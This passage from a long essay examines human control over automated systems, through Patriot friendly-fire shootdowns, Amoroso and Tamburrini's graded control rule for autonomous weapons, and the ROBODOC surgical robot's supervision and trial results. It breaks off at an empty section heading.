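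In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Two of the eleven Patriot engagements by American units had been against friendly aircraft. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) attributes this partly to automation bias, which he defines as unwarranted over-reliance on automation. People affected by it monitor a machine less carefully and tend to do whatever it recommends.

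Hawley attributes the bias to the Army rather than to these particular soldiers. Tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft, but training did not cover this. After the system's apparent success against Scuds in 1991, crews continued to believe that it would not mistake an aircraft for a missile. The Army put inexperienced people in key positions and trained them with what its own investigators called "rote drills". The investigators concluded that the Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

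Automation bias explains some parts of these shootdowns better than others. In the strict sense, it means following a machine against one's own evidence or judgment, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had hardly any evidence of their own. They had no identification reply from the aircraft and no wider picture of the airspace, so believing the screen was not obviously irrational. The bias lay more in a doctrine that told crews to fire early based on that screen. In the F/A-18 case, the operators could compare one another's reports, but these gave them less support than they thought. Two batteries with the same kind of radar and software can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between a radar and, say, a pilot who can see the target.

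*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the Army's use of the Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, its ship-based air-defence system. It concludes that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways, and that their training and doctrine can create or reduce automation bias. Mishaps can still happen even where an organisation tries to prevent them, especially when people are under stress.

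People can also misidentify aircraft for reasons that have little to do with trusting a computer. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, without serious injuries. Janes reported that the Navy's investigators blamed too little joint training, poor cohesion in the carrier group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the ship, which seems to mean that too few people challenged the mistake. Removing automation from air defence would therefore not end such accidents.

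### Authority to intervene and the means to use it

The Patriot crews had the formal power that a human in or on the loop is supposed to have. Meaningful control also requires information, time and competence, and in 2003 the crews had too little of each.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw it classified on their screen as an approaching missile, and they had few independent means of checking this. With a good connection, a minute might have been enough to question a neighbouring unit, but their connection was poor and they had been trained to shoot early. The officer in the F/A-18 case could have stopped the launch, but by Hawley's account he did not understand what his own order would do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires someone who understands what a system can do, and an officer who does not know which mode his batteries are in cannot meet it.

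Hawley doubts that more motivated crews would have done much better. Supervising an automated system means staying alert for hours while nothing happens, then rebuilding a picture of the whole situation in seconds when something does. People are bad at both. They also lose practice because the machine does the routine work, so when they have to step in, they are slow to respond and know too little about the situation. Hawley found that automation often increases the need for skill, since an operator has to understand how the system reaches its results to know when to overrule it. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice.

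American rules already required "positive human control" over such weapons, but nobody had clearly defined the term. Hawley writes that officials considered the requirement met even with little more than "a warm body" at the controls. The Patriot operators were in a similar position to the woman at Article 36's fire button, except that they had a screen and had been told to trust it.

### Attempts to restore control

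After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This gave the decision to fire to people with a wider view, but a ballistic missile often arrives before a unit can get permission. Hawley says the restriction effectively took the Patriot out of the war. The units did not fire again, and luckily no more ballistic missiles came that they needed to shoot down.

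The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement, with new software, displays and training to make it possible. The Army later added a Weapon Safe setting, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). With this setting on, the battery cannot attack a track until an operator explicitly consents. This gives crews what they wanted from putting launchers on standby, without the danger that readying a launcher will cause it to fire.

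Weapon Safe puts a human back in the loop but cannot ensure that her judgment is good. Hawley's team expected to improve the equipment but found that each change also required more training. The team's demonstration course, in which expert instructors made operators practise difficult cases repeatedly, met its goals. Units could then buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method and kept moving soldiers to other jobs before they became experts. In 2017 Hawley wrote that crews now learned to question the computer's classifications, but that tests of new software still produced mistakes like those of 2003, particularly when testers departed from the script.

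### Reasons to keep automatic defences

The Patriot also protected its assigned areas from ballistic missiles, as the Army intended. The Defense Science Board found that the batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened those areas. It counted eight interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. The missiles were fairly slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight, so this was not the hardest possible test. Nobody can say how many people the missiles would have killed if the Patriot had not been there. But coalition commanders feared chemical warheads, and the Army could easily have lost more than three people without the Patriot.

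Despite his criticism, Hawley supports highly automated defences against many ballistic missiles arriving together. Operators who insisted on checking every track in such an attack would be overwhelmed, and some missiles would get through. People would then die because operators trusted the machine too little, rather than too much as in 2003.

The Patriot's successes do not justify the way the Army used it. Narrower criteria, the right codes, a working radio link and a habit of questioning lone tracks would have made the Tornado's loss less likely without disabling the defence against ballistic missiles.

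Allowing automatic fire only at ballistic missiles and requiring consent for everything else might have saved the Tornado, but not White, because the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles and the computer had classified the track as one. The number of missiles arriving at once may be a better basis for deciding when to allow automatic fire. The Army had designed its procedures for heavy attacks, but in Iraq it faced nine missiles in thirty days. Crews could have decided for themselves whether to fire at isolated tracks and switched to automatic fire when an attack became too large to handle, provided they knew which mode their battery was in.

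This becomes harder when missiles and friendly aircraft are in the air together, as the Defense Science Board expected they would be in future wars. On 1 March 2026, during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) does not name the weapon involved, so the incident is not evidence against automation in particular. But during such an attack, crews most need the speed of automation and have the least time to check its decisions.

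The Patriot had only operational autonomy. Schraagen argues in *Bounded Autonomy* that weapons have no other kind, because they act alone only within limits that people set. In 2003 those limits were too wide for a sky full of friendly aircraft, and the people supervising the batteries lacked what they needed to notice errors in time.

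## A proposed rule for weapons: strict control unless an exception is agreed

A heavy missile attack and a single doubtful track need different degrees of human control. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore propose that a person choose every target unless states have agreed that a particular kind of weapon, used in a particular way, needs less control.

In *Filling the Empty Box*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) reject several rules that treat all weapons alike. One is the Dutch government's view that commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack, even if nobody supervises the weapon after launch. They see some use for this in deliberate targeting, where planners already know that a target exists and where it is. They think it fails in dynamic targeting, where a weapon attacks whatever suitable targets turn up. The state still has a duty to protect civilians after launch, but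 nobody acting for it can then help a family that drives into the area.

A ban on all autonomy in selecting and attacking targets would be too strict, because it would outlaw systems that defend against missiles, rockets and shells, such as the American Phalanx, the Israeli Iron Dome and the German MANTIS. Requiring every weapon to have a supervisor with a veto would allow these defences. But manufacturers could then build attacking weapons that act too fast for any supervisor to follow, and automation bias gets worse when a person can only overrule decisions the machine has already made.

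### The three jobs of human control

Amoroso and Tamburrini start from the reasons for wanting human control and derive three jobs from them. A person's control counts as meaningful only if she can do all three.

One job of the human controller is to act as a fail-safe. Besides proportionality, the law of war requires distinction, which means telling military targets from civilians, and precaution, which means taking all feasible steps to spare civilians. Software can break these principles by making mistakes that a person would easily notice, as the network did when it mistook a school bus for an ostrich. A person therefore has to be able to catch such a mistake before the weapon kills anyone.

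Human control also serves to keep someone accountable. At least one person must know enough about the attack, and have enough power over it, for a court to hold her responsible if it is a crime. Amoroso and Tamburrini do not think a state can make up for the lack of such a person by paying for all the damage its weapons do. Compensation repairs a loss but does not condemn the act on behalf of the international community, as a criminal conviction does.

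The remaining job is to ensure that a moral agent takes the decisions that affect the lives, bodies and property of people, including enemy soldiers. This requirement rests on the argument from dignity and shares its weaknesses.

An arrangement can provide for one of these jobs but not another. For example, an officer who signs a form accepting responsibility for everything a drone does may be formally accountable, but she cannot act as a fail-safe if she cannot see what the drone is about to hit.

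### Five levels of control

To specify how much control a rule requires, Amoroso and Tamburrini slightly adapt a scale by Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons.

| Level | What the program does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not select targets | Selects the target and starts the attack |
| 2 | Suggests alternative targets | Chooses which to attack |
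| 3 | Selects a target | Must approve it before the attack |
| 4 | Selects and attacks targets | Supervises, and can override or abort |
| 5 | Selects and attacks targets | Sets the mission's goals beforehand and has no further part |

The human is in the loop at levels 1 to 3, on the loop at level 4 and out of the loop at level 5. The largest practical difference is between levels 3 and 4, because a level 4 weapon attacks if the operator is distracted or her screen freezes, while a level 3 weapon does not fire.

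The scale does not account for how far away the person is. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* questions whether someone 4,000 miles from where a weapon is released can exercise meaningful control. But an operator on another continent with clear video may know more about the target than a gunner ten kilometres from it.

The quality of human control depends on more than the level number. Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, warns against presenting targets in ranked order, because people tend to accept the top one unless they have the time and attention to deliberate. A level 2 operator who always takes the first suggestion is only approving the program's choice, as she would at level 3. If the program finds only one candidate, she can only approve or reject it, as at level 3.

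Amoroso and Tamburrini try to prevent this through training and design. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, they require a weapon to present its data in a form people can understand and to explain why it suggests a target. They regard weapons that cannot do this as incompatible with meaningful control, and they admitted in 2019 that most systems built on deep neural networks could not. Taken literally, this requirement would exclude many of the weapons armies most want, whatever level of human control they are under.

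### The default and its exceptions

Every weapon requires level 1 or 2 control unless states have specifically exempted it. Less human control is acceptable only if states agree to it and a human can still do all three jobs.

Each exception would take the form of an "if-then" rule. The "if" part describes the weapon's task, environment and means, and the "then" part gives the level of control. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects and works in a sufficiently structured setting, then a human must supervise it and be able to override its choices, which is level 4. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest some guidelines for writing these rules:

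- Level 3 may be enough for deliberate targeting. People have already chosen the target, so the operator only has to confirm that nothing has changed that would make the attack unlawful.
- Level 3 may also be enough for weapons that attack people or crewed vehicles where there are no civilians, as in some deserts or on the high seas. The operator can still check whether anyone has surrendered or is too badly hurt to fight.
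- Level 4 is acceptable only for weapons that do nothing but defend against objects.
- The ability to loiter, to learn or to work in a swarm makes a weapon less predictable, and is a reason to insist on level 1 or 2.
- Level 5 is unacceptable, unless the limits on place and time are so tight that every choice of target can reliably be traced to a person.

The qualification about level 5 matters for missiles that can divide a group of targets among themselves so that no two hit the same one. If an operator has identified a particular line of tanks and fired such missiles at it, Amoroso and Tamburrini count this as level 1, even though each missile seems to select its own target, as at level 5. They do so because nobody would deny that the operator chose those tanks.

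Amoroso and Tamburrini judge the British Brimstone missile differently when it searches a "kill box", an area that the operator has marked out. They call this a borderline case and would not exempt it. The operator must believe that there are targets inside the box, since the missile cannot wait for one to arrive, but has not picked them. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that an early Brimstone, which worked only in this way, did not fit Britain's rules for using force in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force urgently requested a version that let a person select the target with a laser.

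Amoroso and Tamburrini would require level 3, where a person must approve an attack, even where there are no civilians. They apply this to South Korea's robotic sentry guns, which watch the demilitarised zone on the border with North Korea, where hardly anyone goes. They report that one such gun, the SGR-A1, could apparently work without human approval, but that as of 2019 South Korea did not seem to have used it that way. Approval matters even here because a man walking south across the zone might be an attacker or a defector, and an operator can wait to see what he does with his hands.

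The main difference from the Red Cross proposal is the strict default. The Red Cross rules would allow, within limits, a new kind of weapon that no diplomat had thought of, if it attacked only objects and behaved predictably. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's rule, a person would have to choose each of its targets until states agreed otherwise.

That strengthens the default but also makes it hard to persuade governments to accept it. Any government whose consent was necessary could block an exception, perhaps because its rivals would benefit. Navies would also be in breach as soon as the treaty took effect unless it exempted their missile defences. Amoroso and Tamburrini hope the prospect of such exemptions would make the major military powers less hostile to a binding rule.

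The main alternative is for each state to review its own weapons, an approach that Switzerland suggested and many military powers supported. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) describes Directive 3000.09 as a deliberate decision to permit weapons that make targeting "decisions". Amoroso and Tamburrini like several of the directive's restrictions, but senior American officials can waive them. A weapon that fails its review one year could pass the next if the policy changes, and another country could approve it under different criteria.

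### A ship's defence against missiles

A warship in open water, far from other vessels and air routes, might have a radar-guided gun like the Phalanx, which can detect and fire at incoming missiles by itself.

The gun's task is purely defensive, and its targets are objects. Its environment contains few things it could hit by mistake. It uses radar, has a short range and applies criteria that do not change during use. All of this favours an exception at level 4.

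A human may not have time to do the three jobs. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers the last three kilometres to a ship in ten seconds. If an officer had to approve each shot, some missiles would hit the ship while she was deciding. But if the gun fires without approval, a supervisor has very little time to notice a mistake and stop it. Amoroso and Tamburrini concede in a footnote that some defensive functions may be too fast for people to follow. They suggest special rules for such weapons, with a display whose colours show how closely an incoming object resembles known projectiles.

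The crew take most of the fail-safe precautions before any missile appears. The captain decides when to switch the gun to automatic, and an officer switches it back when a helicopter is due to land. These decisions also establish who is accountable, because a court can ask whether the captain and the officer knew or should have known that a friendly aircraft was near. A moral agent does not need to approve each shot, provided that the gun fires only at missiles.

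The gun meets that condition only if it can tell a missile from an aircraft, which the Patriot's computer failed to do in 2003. If the gun could also fire at crewed aircraft, it would no longer defend only against objects, and someone would have to approve each attack on an aircraft. A busy strait with airliners overhead would also rule out level 4, because the environment would no longer be structured.

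The risk to nearby ships also matters. In February 1991, during an Iraqi missile attack, the battleship *Missouri* released a cloud of metal strips to confuse the missile's radar. The Phalanx on a nearby American frigate, the *Jarrett*, was in automatic mode. It fired at the cloud and hit the battleship.

The Phalanx has also worked as intended in recent combat. In January 2024 the American destroyer *Gravely* used one to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile. The interception shows the gun is useful at very short range, but not how much control the crew had left to the machine.

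The long acceptance of such guns does not by itself justify an exception. Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control*, ask how far current practice should shape future rules, given that people already have limited control over some weapons. The three jobs are a better test, and the gun passes only in the right surroundings and with a crew who know when to turn it off.

### A loitering munition in a town

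Suppose an army wants to send a loitering munition over a town for two hours to find and destroy armoured vehicles. Its task is to attack vehicles with people inside, and nobody knows in advance which vehicles it will find. Its environment is full of civilians who move unpredictably. Its means include loitering and software that learned to recognise vehicles from examples. None of these features supports an exception, so the default of strict control applies.

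At level 5, nobody could stop the munition from hitting an ambulance it had mistaken for an armoured vehicle. The commander could say afterwards that she could not have foreseen the mistake, and no person would have decided to attack those particular people. At level 4, an operator could in principle intervene, but if she was watching several munitions or lost the video for a moment, the attack would go ahead. At level 3, she would have time to refuse, but she would be judging a target the software had already picked.

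The munition should therefore operate at level 1 or 2. It could send the operator pictures of three possible targets, and she would choose one or none. To do the three jobs, she would need to see what was around each vehicle, know why the software had selected it, and have enough time to think.

Level 3 might be enough if planners had already identified one armoured vehicle in a particular yard, with the operator confirming that the vehicle was still there and that no civilians had come near. It might also be enough for a search for tanks in an empty desert. Level 4 would not be permitted even if the enemy vehicles had no crews, because the munition is used to attack rather than defend.

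Radio jamming is the hardest problem for this rule. If the enemy cuts the link, the operator can't choose a target, so the munition has to break off its attack. An army that obeys the rule loses attacks that a less scrupulous opponent would carry out. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have used a partial solution. The operator selects a vehicle while she still has a picture, and the drone then steers itself to that vehicle even if the link fails. This is level 1 on Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale, because a person selected the target.

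Some existing weapons can go further. Amoroso and Tamburrini's main example is the Israeli Harpy NG, which can search an area for up to nine hours and attack enemy radars without further instructions. It targets equipment, but an enemy can drive a mobile radar up to a school or hospital while the Harpy is in the air.

Even when a weapon can attack by itself, outsiders have difficulty telling after an attack whether it was operating at level 5 or level 1. The best-known alleged case of a weapon attacking by itself comes from Libya. In 2021, a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces allied to the Libyan government had pursued retreating fighters in 2020 with drones and loitering munitions, including the Turkish Kargu-2. The panel described such weapons as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that a Kargu-2 had selected and attacked anyone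 by itself. The manufacturer said that the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button.

### Arkin's argument and the replies

Strict control by default would be a mistake if it led to more civilian deaths. Ronald Arkin argued in 2009 that autonomous weapons might eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. He attributed soldiers' poor record partly to fear, anger and frustration, which machines don't have. Engineers could also program a machine to hold its fire when in doubt, because it has no need to protect itself. It might also aim more precisely.

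Arkin did not claim that such machines existed. He listed "daunting problems" that engineers had to solve first, including how to make software recognise targets well enough, and did not assume they would succeed. Amoroso and Tamburrini infer that current and foreseeable weapons fall short, in many situations, of a properly trained and conscientious soldier. That is a higher standard than Arkin's. A machine could be worse than a conscientious soldier and still kill fewer civilians than the exhausted and frightened soldiers an army may actually have.

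Amoroso and Tamburrini have a better reply, which holds even if machines outperform soldiers on average. People and machines make different kinds of mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's. Suppose a weapon wrongly identifies 2% of civilian vehicles as military, and a less accurate operator misidentifies 5% of the same vehicles. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about only 0.1% of the vehicles. Requiring both to agree would prevent 95% of the weapon's mistaken attacks, though the operator would also sometimes veto a genuine target.

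The benefit of human control depends on the operator and the weapon making unrelated mistakes. An operator who always accepts the software's output adds nothing, and one who looks at the same blurred picture may make a mistake for the same reason. Amoroso and Tamburrini's requirements for training and design are therefore essential to their argument. Researchers could test the fail-safe argument by comparing the weapon alone, the operator alone and the two together in realistic conditions. If the weapon alone did best, that argument would favour less human control. The case for strict control by default would then depend on accountability and dignity, which better software can't provide.

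Another reply to Arkin is that autonomous weapons could make wars more common, because a government that can attack without risking its own soldiers may be more willing to start one. If these weapons halved the civilian deaths in each war but made wars three times as common, total civilian deaths would rise by half. Rival states might also race to build faster weapons, since each would fear being too slow. Two opposing systems could then react to each other and start or widen a conflict before anyone understood what was happening.

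Nobody has good evidence about the size of these effects, and cheap remotely controlled drones also let governments fight without risking soldiers. The argument about speed is more specific to autonomy. If a person has to choose each target, attacks can proceed only as fast as people can think. Amoroso and Tamburrini regard this as a further benefit of their rule, which they base on moral duties. They acknowledge that defensive weapons at level 4 are an exception, since they must react faster than people can. A gun that fires only at missiles is unlikely to start a war, though an air-defence battery might start one by shooting down another country's airliner.

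### Control exercised beforehand

Wood (2026) defends control by limits set before launch, using Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. In Wood's view, meaningful control requires a human only in the policy loop. Requiring a human in the firing loop as well would in effect ban many weapons that armies have used for decades, including some missile defences.

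Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A responsible commander who knows this keeps it away from building sites and farmland, or uses it at night, when farmers are at home but enemy tanks are still deployed. She can also require several sensors to agree before it attacks, or add a camera where there are many kinds of vehicle. If she then orders it to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square, Wood holds that she has willed each strike. The weapon may still hit a bulldozer by mistake, but a soldier who throws a grenade into a building also risks killing a civilian he can't see, and nobody says he has lost control of the grenade.

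Amoroso and Tamburrini, like Wood, criticise rules that treat every weapon alike, and they would exempt missile defences, so his criticism does not apply to their proposal. The ship's crew control their gun mainly in advance, much as Wood recommends. He also wants narrow limits on place and time, and his argument assumes that weapons do not learn during use. He disagrees with Amoroso and Tamburrini about weapons that attack, and about who decides when the limits are tight enough.

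The best answer to Wood is that a commander's knowledge goes out of date. Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition of control, under which a commander controls an outcome if some order of hers would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and it would not happen without that order. To know that she has this control, she must be confident that the battlefield still resembles her picture of it. That confidence declines over time, and faster where many people and machines are moving about.

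The longer a weapon searches an area, the more likely civilians are to enter it. Suppose the chance of this is 2% in any ten minutes, independent of other periods. The risk is then 2% for an attack that finishes within ten minutes, but 1 − 0.98⁵⁴, or about 66%, over nine hours, the longest that a Harpy NG can search. Limits set before launch may therefore be enough for a short attack on an isolated column but not for a long patrol.

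The comparison with a grenade also ignores the chance to reconsider after launch. A soldier can't call back a grenade, so he has to do all his thinking before he throws it, but an army can often give a loitering munition a camera and a radio link. The law requires all *feasible* precautions, and these include a second look when the equipment allows one.

Wood's stronger point is that level 2 software, which recommends targets, may weaken human control more than an autonomous weapon does. A commander who sets the limits for an autonomous weapon has to think through the whole attack, whereas an analyst working through a list of suggestions may start approving them without thinking. If Wood is right, the default could favour the more dangerous arrangement. Amoroso and Tamburrini can answer that level 2 counts as meaningful control only if the operator has understandable information and proper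 training, but a state could call its system level 2 without providing either.

Wood and his opponents nearly agree about an attack that lasts a few minutes over empty ground. Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept even level 5 for such an attack if the limits were tight enough to trace every choice to a person, but they would still want states to agree on which attacks qualify. Wood assumes good faith, but states would still need that agreement because each side in a war will doubt the other's good faith.

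### Checking that states comply

A graded rule is hard to enforce because nobody can see a weapon's level from the outside. An inspector can count missiles, but a loitering munition that needs human approval to attack in peacetime might not need it after a software update. The exceptions make enforcement harder still, because a state accused of using level 5 in a town could reply that it had been carrying out a level 3 attack on a target it had already identified.

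Amoroso and Tamburrini leave most of this problem to others, but they make two suggestions. States should notify one another when they want to rely on an exception and explain why it applies. They also endorse Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann's proposal that states keep a record of each attack. A treaty organisation could ask to see the records when it had enough evidence to suspect illegal autonomous operation.

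Such records could show which operator chose a target, what she saw and how long she took. An approval given half a second after the picture appeared would suggest that she had not made a real judgment. But the records would also reveal military secrets, and a government that had broken the rule would have strong reason to alter or withhold them. States could make alteration harder to hide by depositing a coded fingerprint of each record soon after the attack. The fingerprint would later show whether anyone had changed the record since then, without revealing its contents.

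A complete ban on level 5 would face the same difficulty, since inspectors would still have to find out whether a person had approved an attack. The strict default makes enforcement somewhat easier, because a state that gave its weapons more autonomy would have to name the exception it was using. Armies also follow rules that outsiders can rarely check at the time, such as the rule against excessive civilian harm, because their own lawyers and officers apply them. Similarly, a navy that intended to comply could use the levels to train its crews even without inspections.

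## ROBODOC: a robot that mills bone under supervision

In *Medical robotics*, Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) proposed six levels of autonomy for surgical robots, based on how much of the treatment the robot plans and performs. The weapons scale is based instead on who selects the target.

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Copies the surgeon's movements | Controls every movement | da Vinci |
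| 1 | Blocks or corrects some movements | Moves the tool and can override the robot | RIO, which helps to cut bone |
| 2 | Performs a task by itself | Chooses the task, watches and can stop the robot | ROBODOC |
| 3 | Works out how to do a task | Chooses or approves the plan, then supervises | CyberKnife, which aims radiation at tumours |
| 4 | Performs a whole operation | Supervises | A hypothetical robotic trainee surgeon |
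| 5 | Performs a whole operation | Nothing | None |

Yang and colleagues expect the treating doctor to remain in control "to a significant extent" at every level below 5. *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues, 2019) examines what this control requires at levels 0 to 3. Tamburrini also helped devise the graded rule for weapons, and the paper, like that rule, considers a robot's task, environment and means.

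### Robots that copy or resist the surgeon

A surgeon using the da Vinci sits at a console and moves a pair of controls, and instruments inside the patient copy her movements. The robot scales her movements down and filters out the tremor in her hands. Both corrections bring the result closer to what she intended, so Ficuciello and colleagues think the design itself keeps her in control. They add that "robotic surgery" is a misleading name for this, since the robot does no part of the operation on its own.

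At level 1, a robot can work against the surgeon's intentions. Engineers program boundaries called virtual fixtures, which either guide a tool along a path or keep it out of a forbidden region. If the surgeon pushes the tool towards that region, she feels the robot resist. This protects the patient if she slips, but it could harm the patient if she has a good reason to cross the boundary, such as having found diseased tissue on the other side.

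She therefore needs the power to override the robot, and enough time and information to judge whether she should. How closely she has to watch depends partly on whether she marked the boundary herself. If she did, she knows what it protects. Software that learned to draw the boundary from examples may put it in the wrong place, so she has to check it more often.

### How ROBODOC prepares a hip

ROBODOC mills the bone itself rather than only restraining a surgeon's hand. In a cementless hip replacement, the surgeon hollows out the top of the thigh bone and presses in a metal stem, which the bone must grow onto to hold it in place. Surgeons traditionally shape the cavity with a mallet and a rasp, judging the fit by feel. The University of California, Davis, and IBM developed ROBODOC to cut the cavity more accurately. According to the lecture slides *ROBODOC® System for Total Hip and Knee Replacement*,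 a team first used the robot on a dog in May 1990 and on a person in November 1992.

In the original procedure, the surgeon puts small metal pins into the patient's thigh bone, and the patient has a CT scan. The surgeon then opens the scan on a planning computer, chooses an implant from a set of models and places it in a three-dimensional image of the bone. This plan fixes the shape and position of the cavity before the operation begins.

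In the operating theatre, the team exposes the bone and clamps it to the robot. The robot finds the pins, and its software uses them to match the scan to the real bone. A point at position **x** in the scan is at **y** = R**x** + **t** in the robot's coordinates, where R is a rotation and **t** is a shift. Three pins that are not in a line are enough to determine R and **t**. With only two, the bone could still be at any angle around the line between them, so the software also needs the direction of one pin. The pins required an extra operation and left many patients with knee pain. In a later version without pins, the surgeon touched points on the bone's surface with a measuring device instead.

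The robot then mills the cavity with a high-speed cutter while the surgeon watches, and afterwards she puts in the stem by hand. The specification in *ROBODOC® System* (Jung, 2016) is that the cavity should be less than 1 millimetre from its planned position and within 0.4 millimetres of its planned width.

One of the original safety requirements was that the surgeon "must be in charge at all times". A screen shows her how far the procedure has got, and she holds a control with pause and stop buttons. The robot also pauses on its own if the force on the cutter reaches 1.5 kilograms, and cuts its own power at 3 kilograms. It checks that the cutter's tip stays within 3 millimetres of the planned cavity, using a file separate from the one that contains the cutting path. The arm moves slowly and with limited strength to give people time to intervene.

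Park and Lee explain in *Comparison of Robotic-Assisted and Conventional Manual Implantation* that the surgeon can interrupt a robot like ROBODOC during milling but cannot otherwise change what it does. Most of her control comes earlier, when she makes the plan. If she chooses the wrong implant, the robot will still accurately mill a cavity to fit it.

### Why bone makes supervision easier

A plan made before an operation is useful only if it still matches the patient's body when the cutting starts. Bone doesn't change shape between the scan and the operation, and clamping holds it in the position the software uses. The surgeon is in a better position than a commander who sends a weapon to search a town for hours, because her information stays accurate. She mainly has to watch for a few kinds of failure, such as the bone slipping in its clamp.

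Ficuciello and colleagues contrast bone with soft tissue, which shifts with breathing and blood flow. A robot that stitches an intestine may also be at level 2, but its supervisor has to watch more closely and judge how the robot adapts to changes. The level alone therefore does not determine how closely a surgeon must supervise.

Researchers disagree about ROBODOC's level of autonomy. A table of milestones in *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* puts its first hip operation on a person at level 0 and a knee operation in 2000 at level 2. *Surgery 4.0*, published in August 2026, puts robotic bone milling of this kind at level 4. The disagreement is understandable because the surgeon makes nearly all the decisions but the robot does all the milling, so the level is higher if one counts physical work rather than decisions.

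The same problem affects statistics about the whole field. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) graded the robots that American regulators cleared between 2015 and 2023. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* reports that 86% of cleared robots were at level 1 and 6% at level 3. But it counts the da Vinci as level 1, so the 86% includes machines that do nothing unless a surgeon is controlling them.

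### The clinical evidence

Shunsaku Nishihara and colleagues in Osaka randomly assigned 78 hips to ROBODOC and another 78 to hand rasping, as Healio's *Robotic milling may provide better long-term THA results over manual femoral preparation* (2006) reported. The surgeons planned every operation on the same computer system, so the trial tested only the milling. Ficuciello and colleagues cite it as a comparison of 78 hip replacements, half the actual number, in which no thigh bones broke during robotic operations.

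Five thigh bones broke while the surgeon was inserting the stem, all in the hand-rasping group. That is encouraging for the robot, but the number is small: if the two methods carried the same risk, all five fractures would still fall in one group about 6% of the time. Patients in the robotic group also lost less blood, had better-fitting implants and scored higher on hip function after two years, though their operations took longer.

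A German trial had worse results. Honl, Dierk and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of robotic-assisted and manual implantation of a primary total hip replacement*, randomly assigned 74 patients to ROBODOC and 80 to manual surgery. The system failed in 13 of the 74 robotic operations (18%), and the surgeons had to finish by hand. Robotic operations took 107 minutes on average, compared with 82 for manual ones.

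When the robot completed the operation, it was accurate. The patients' legs differed in length by an average of 0.18 centimetres, compared with 0.96 after manual surgery. But the new joint dislocated in 11 of the 61 patients whose robotic operations went to plan, compared with 3 of the 80 who had manual surgery. Eight of the 61 needed another operation because of repeated dislocation or a severe limp, while none of the manual surgery group did. The robotic group had better hip function at first, but it was no longer better by two years.

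Leaving out the 13 converted patients weakens the comparison, because the groups are no longer the ones formed by random assignment. But the omission can't explain the difference, because even if none of the 13 had a dislocation, the rate among all 74 patients would be 15%, about four times the manual rate.

Honl and colleagues blamed damage to muscle. Every time they reopened a hip the robot had operated on, they found a torn tendon in the gluteus medius, a muscle that steadies the hip. ROBODOC's safety checks covered the shape of the cavity and the force on the cutter, and its plan came from a model of the bone. A surgeon watching the robot mill an accurate cavity might have seen no reason to press stop. The bone's rigidity made the milling predictable, but the robot had to get past soft tissue to reach it.

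It is unclear how far this result applies to other hospitals. The Osaka team used a different implant. *Comparison of Surgical Time, Short-term Adverse Events, and Implant Placement Accuracy*, which pools randomised trials, found dislocations in 4.4% of robotic operations (12 cases) and 0.7% of manual ones (4 cases). But Honl and colleagues had 11 and 3, so their trial probably supplies almost all of the pooled cases.

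ROBODOC was meant to give the stem a closer fit, which would help bone grow onto it and make the implant last. Another Japanese trial tested this by assigning 130 patients to robotic milling or hand rasping. Despite the robot's precision, the two groups had similar hip function after ten years and their implants had survived about equally well, according to OrthoEvidence's *Similar clinical outcome and survivorship over 10 years*.

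### What became of the system

Hospitals installed about fifty ROBODOC systems, mainly in Europe and Asia, and used them for more than 10,000 hip replacements. The textbook *Medical Robotics* says European use stopped after German newspapers reported badly fitted implants. In the German trial, however, the robot-fitted implants were better aligned than those fitted by hand, and the problems were in the muscle. American regulators cleared ROBODOC for hip replacement in 2008, and a successor called TSolution One is based on its design.

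Many of today's hip robots work at level 1, with the surgeon holding the tool. *Robotic-Assisted Total Hip Arthroplasty Compared With Manual Techniques*, a 2026 analysis of 16 studies, found that robotic operations took about eight minutes longer than manual ones and had fewer complications overall, with no significant difference in dislocations or hip function. ROBODOC's poor dislocation record therefore doesn't show that robotic hip surgery is worse in general. Level 2 robots are still used in dentistry, where some can drill the jaw and place an implant by themselves while a clinician supervises, according to *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* (2026).

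### A patient's claim in Germany

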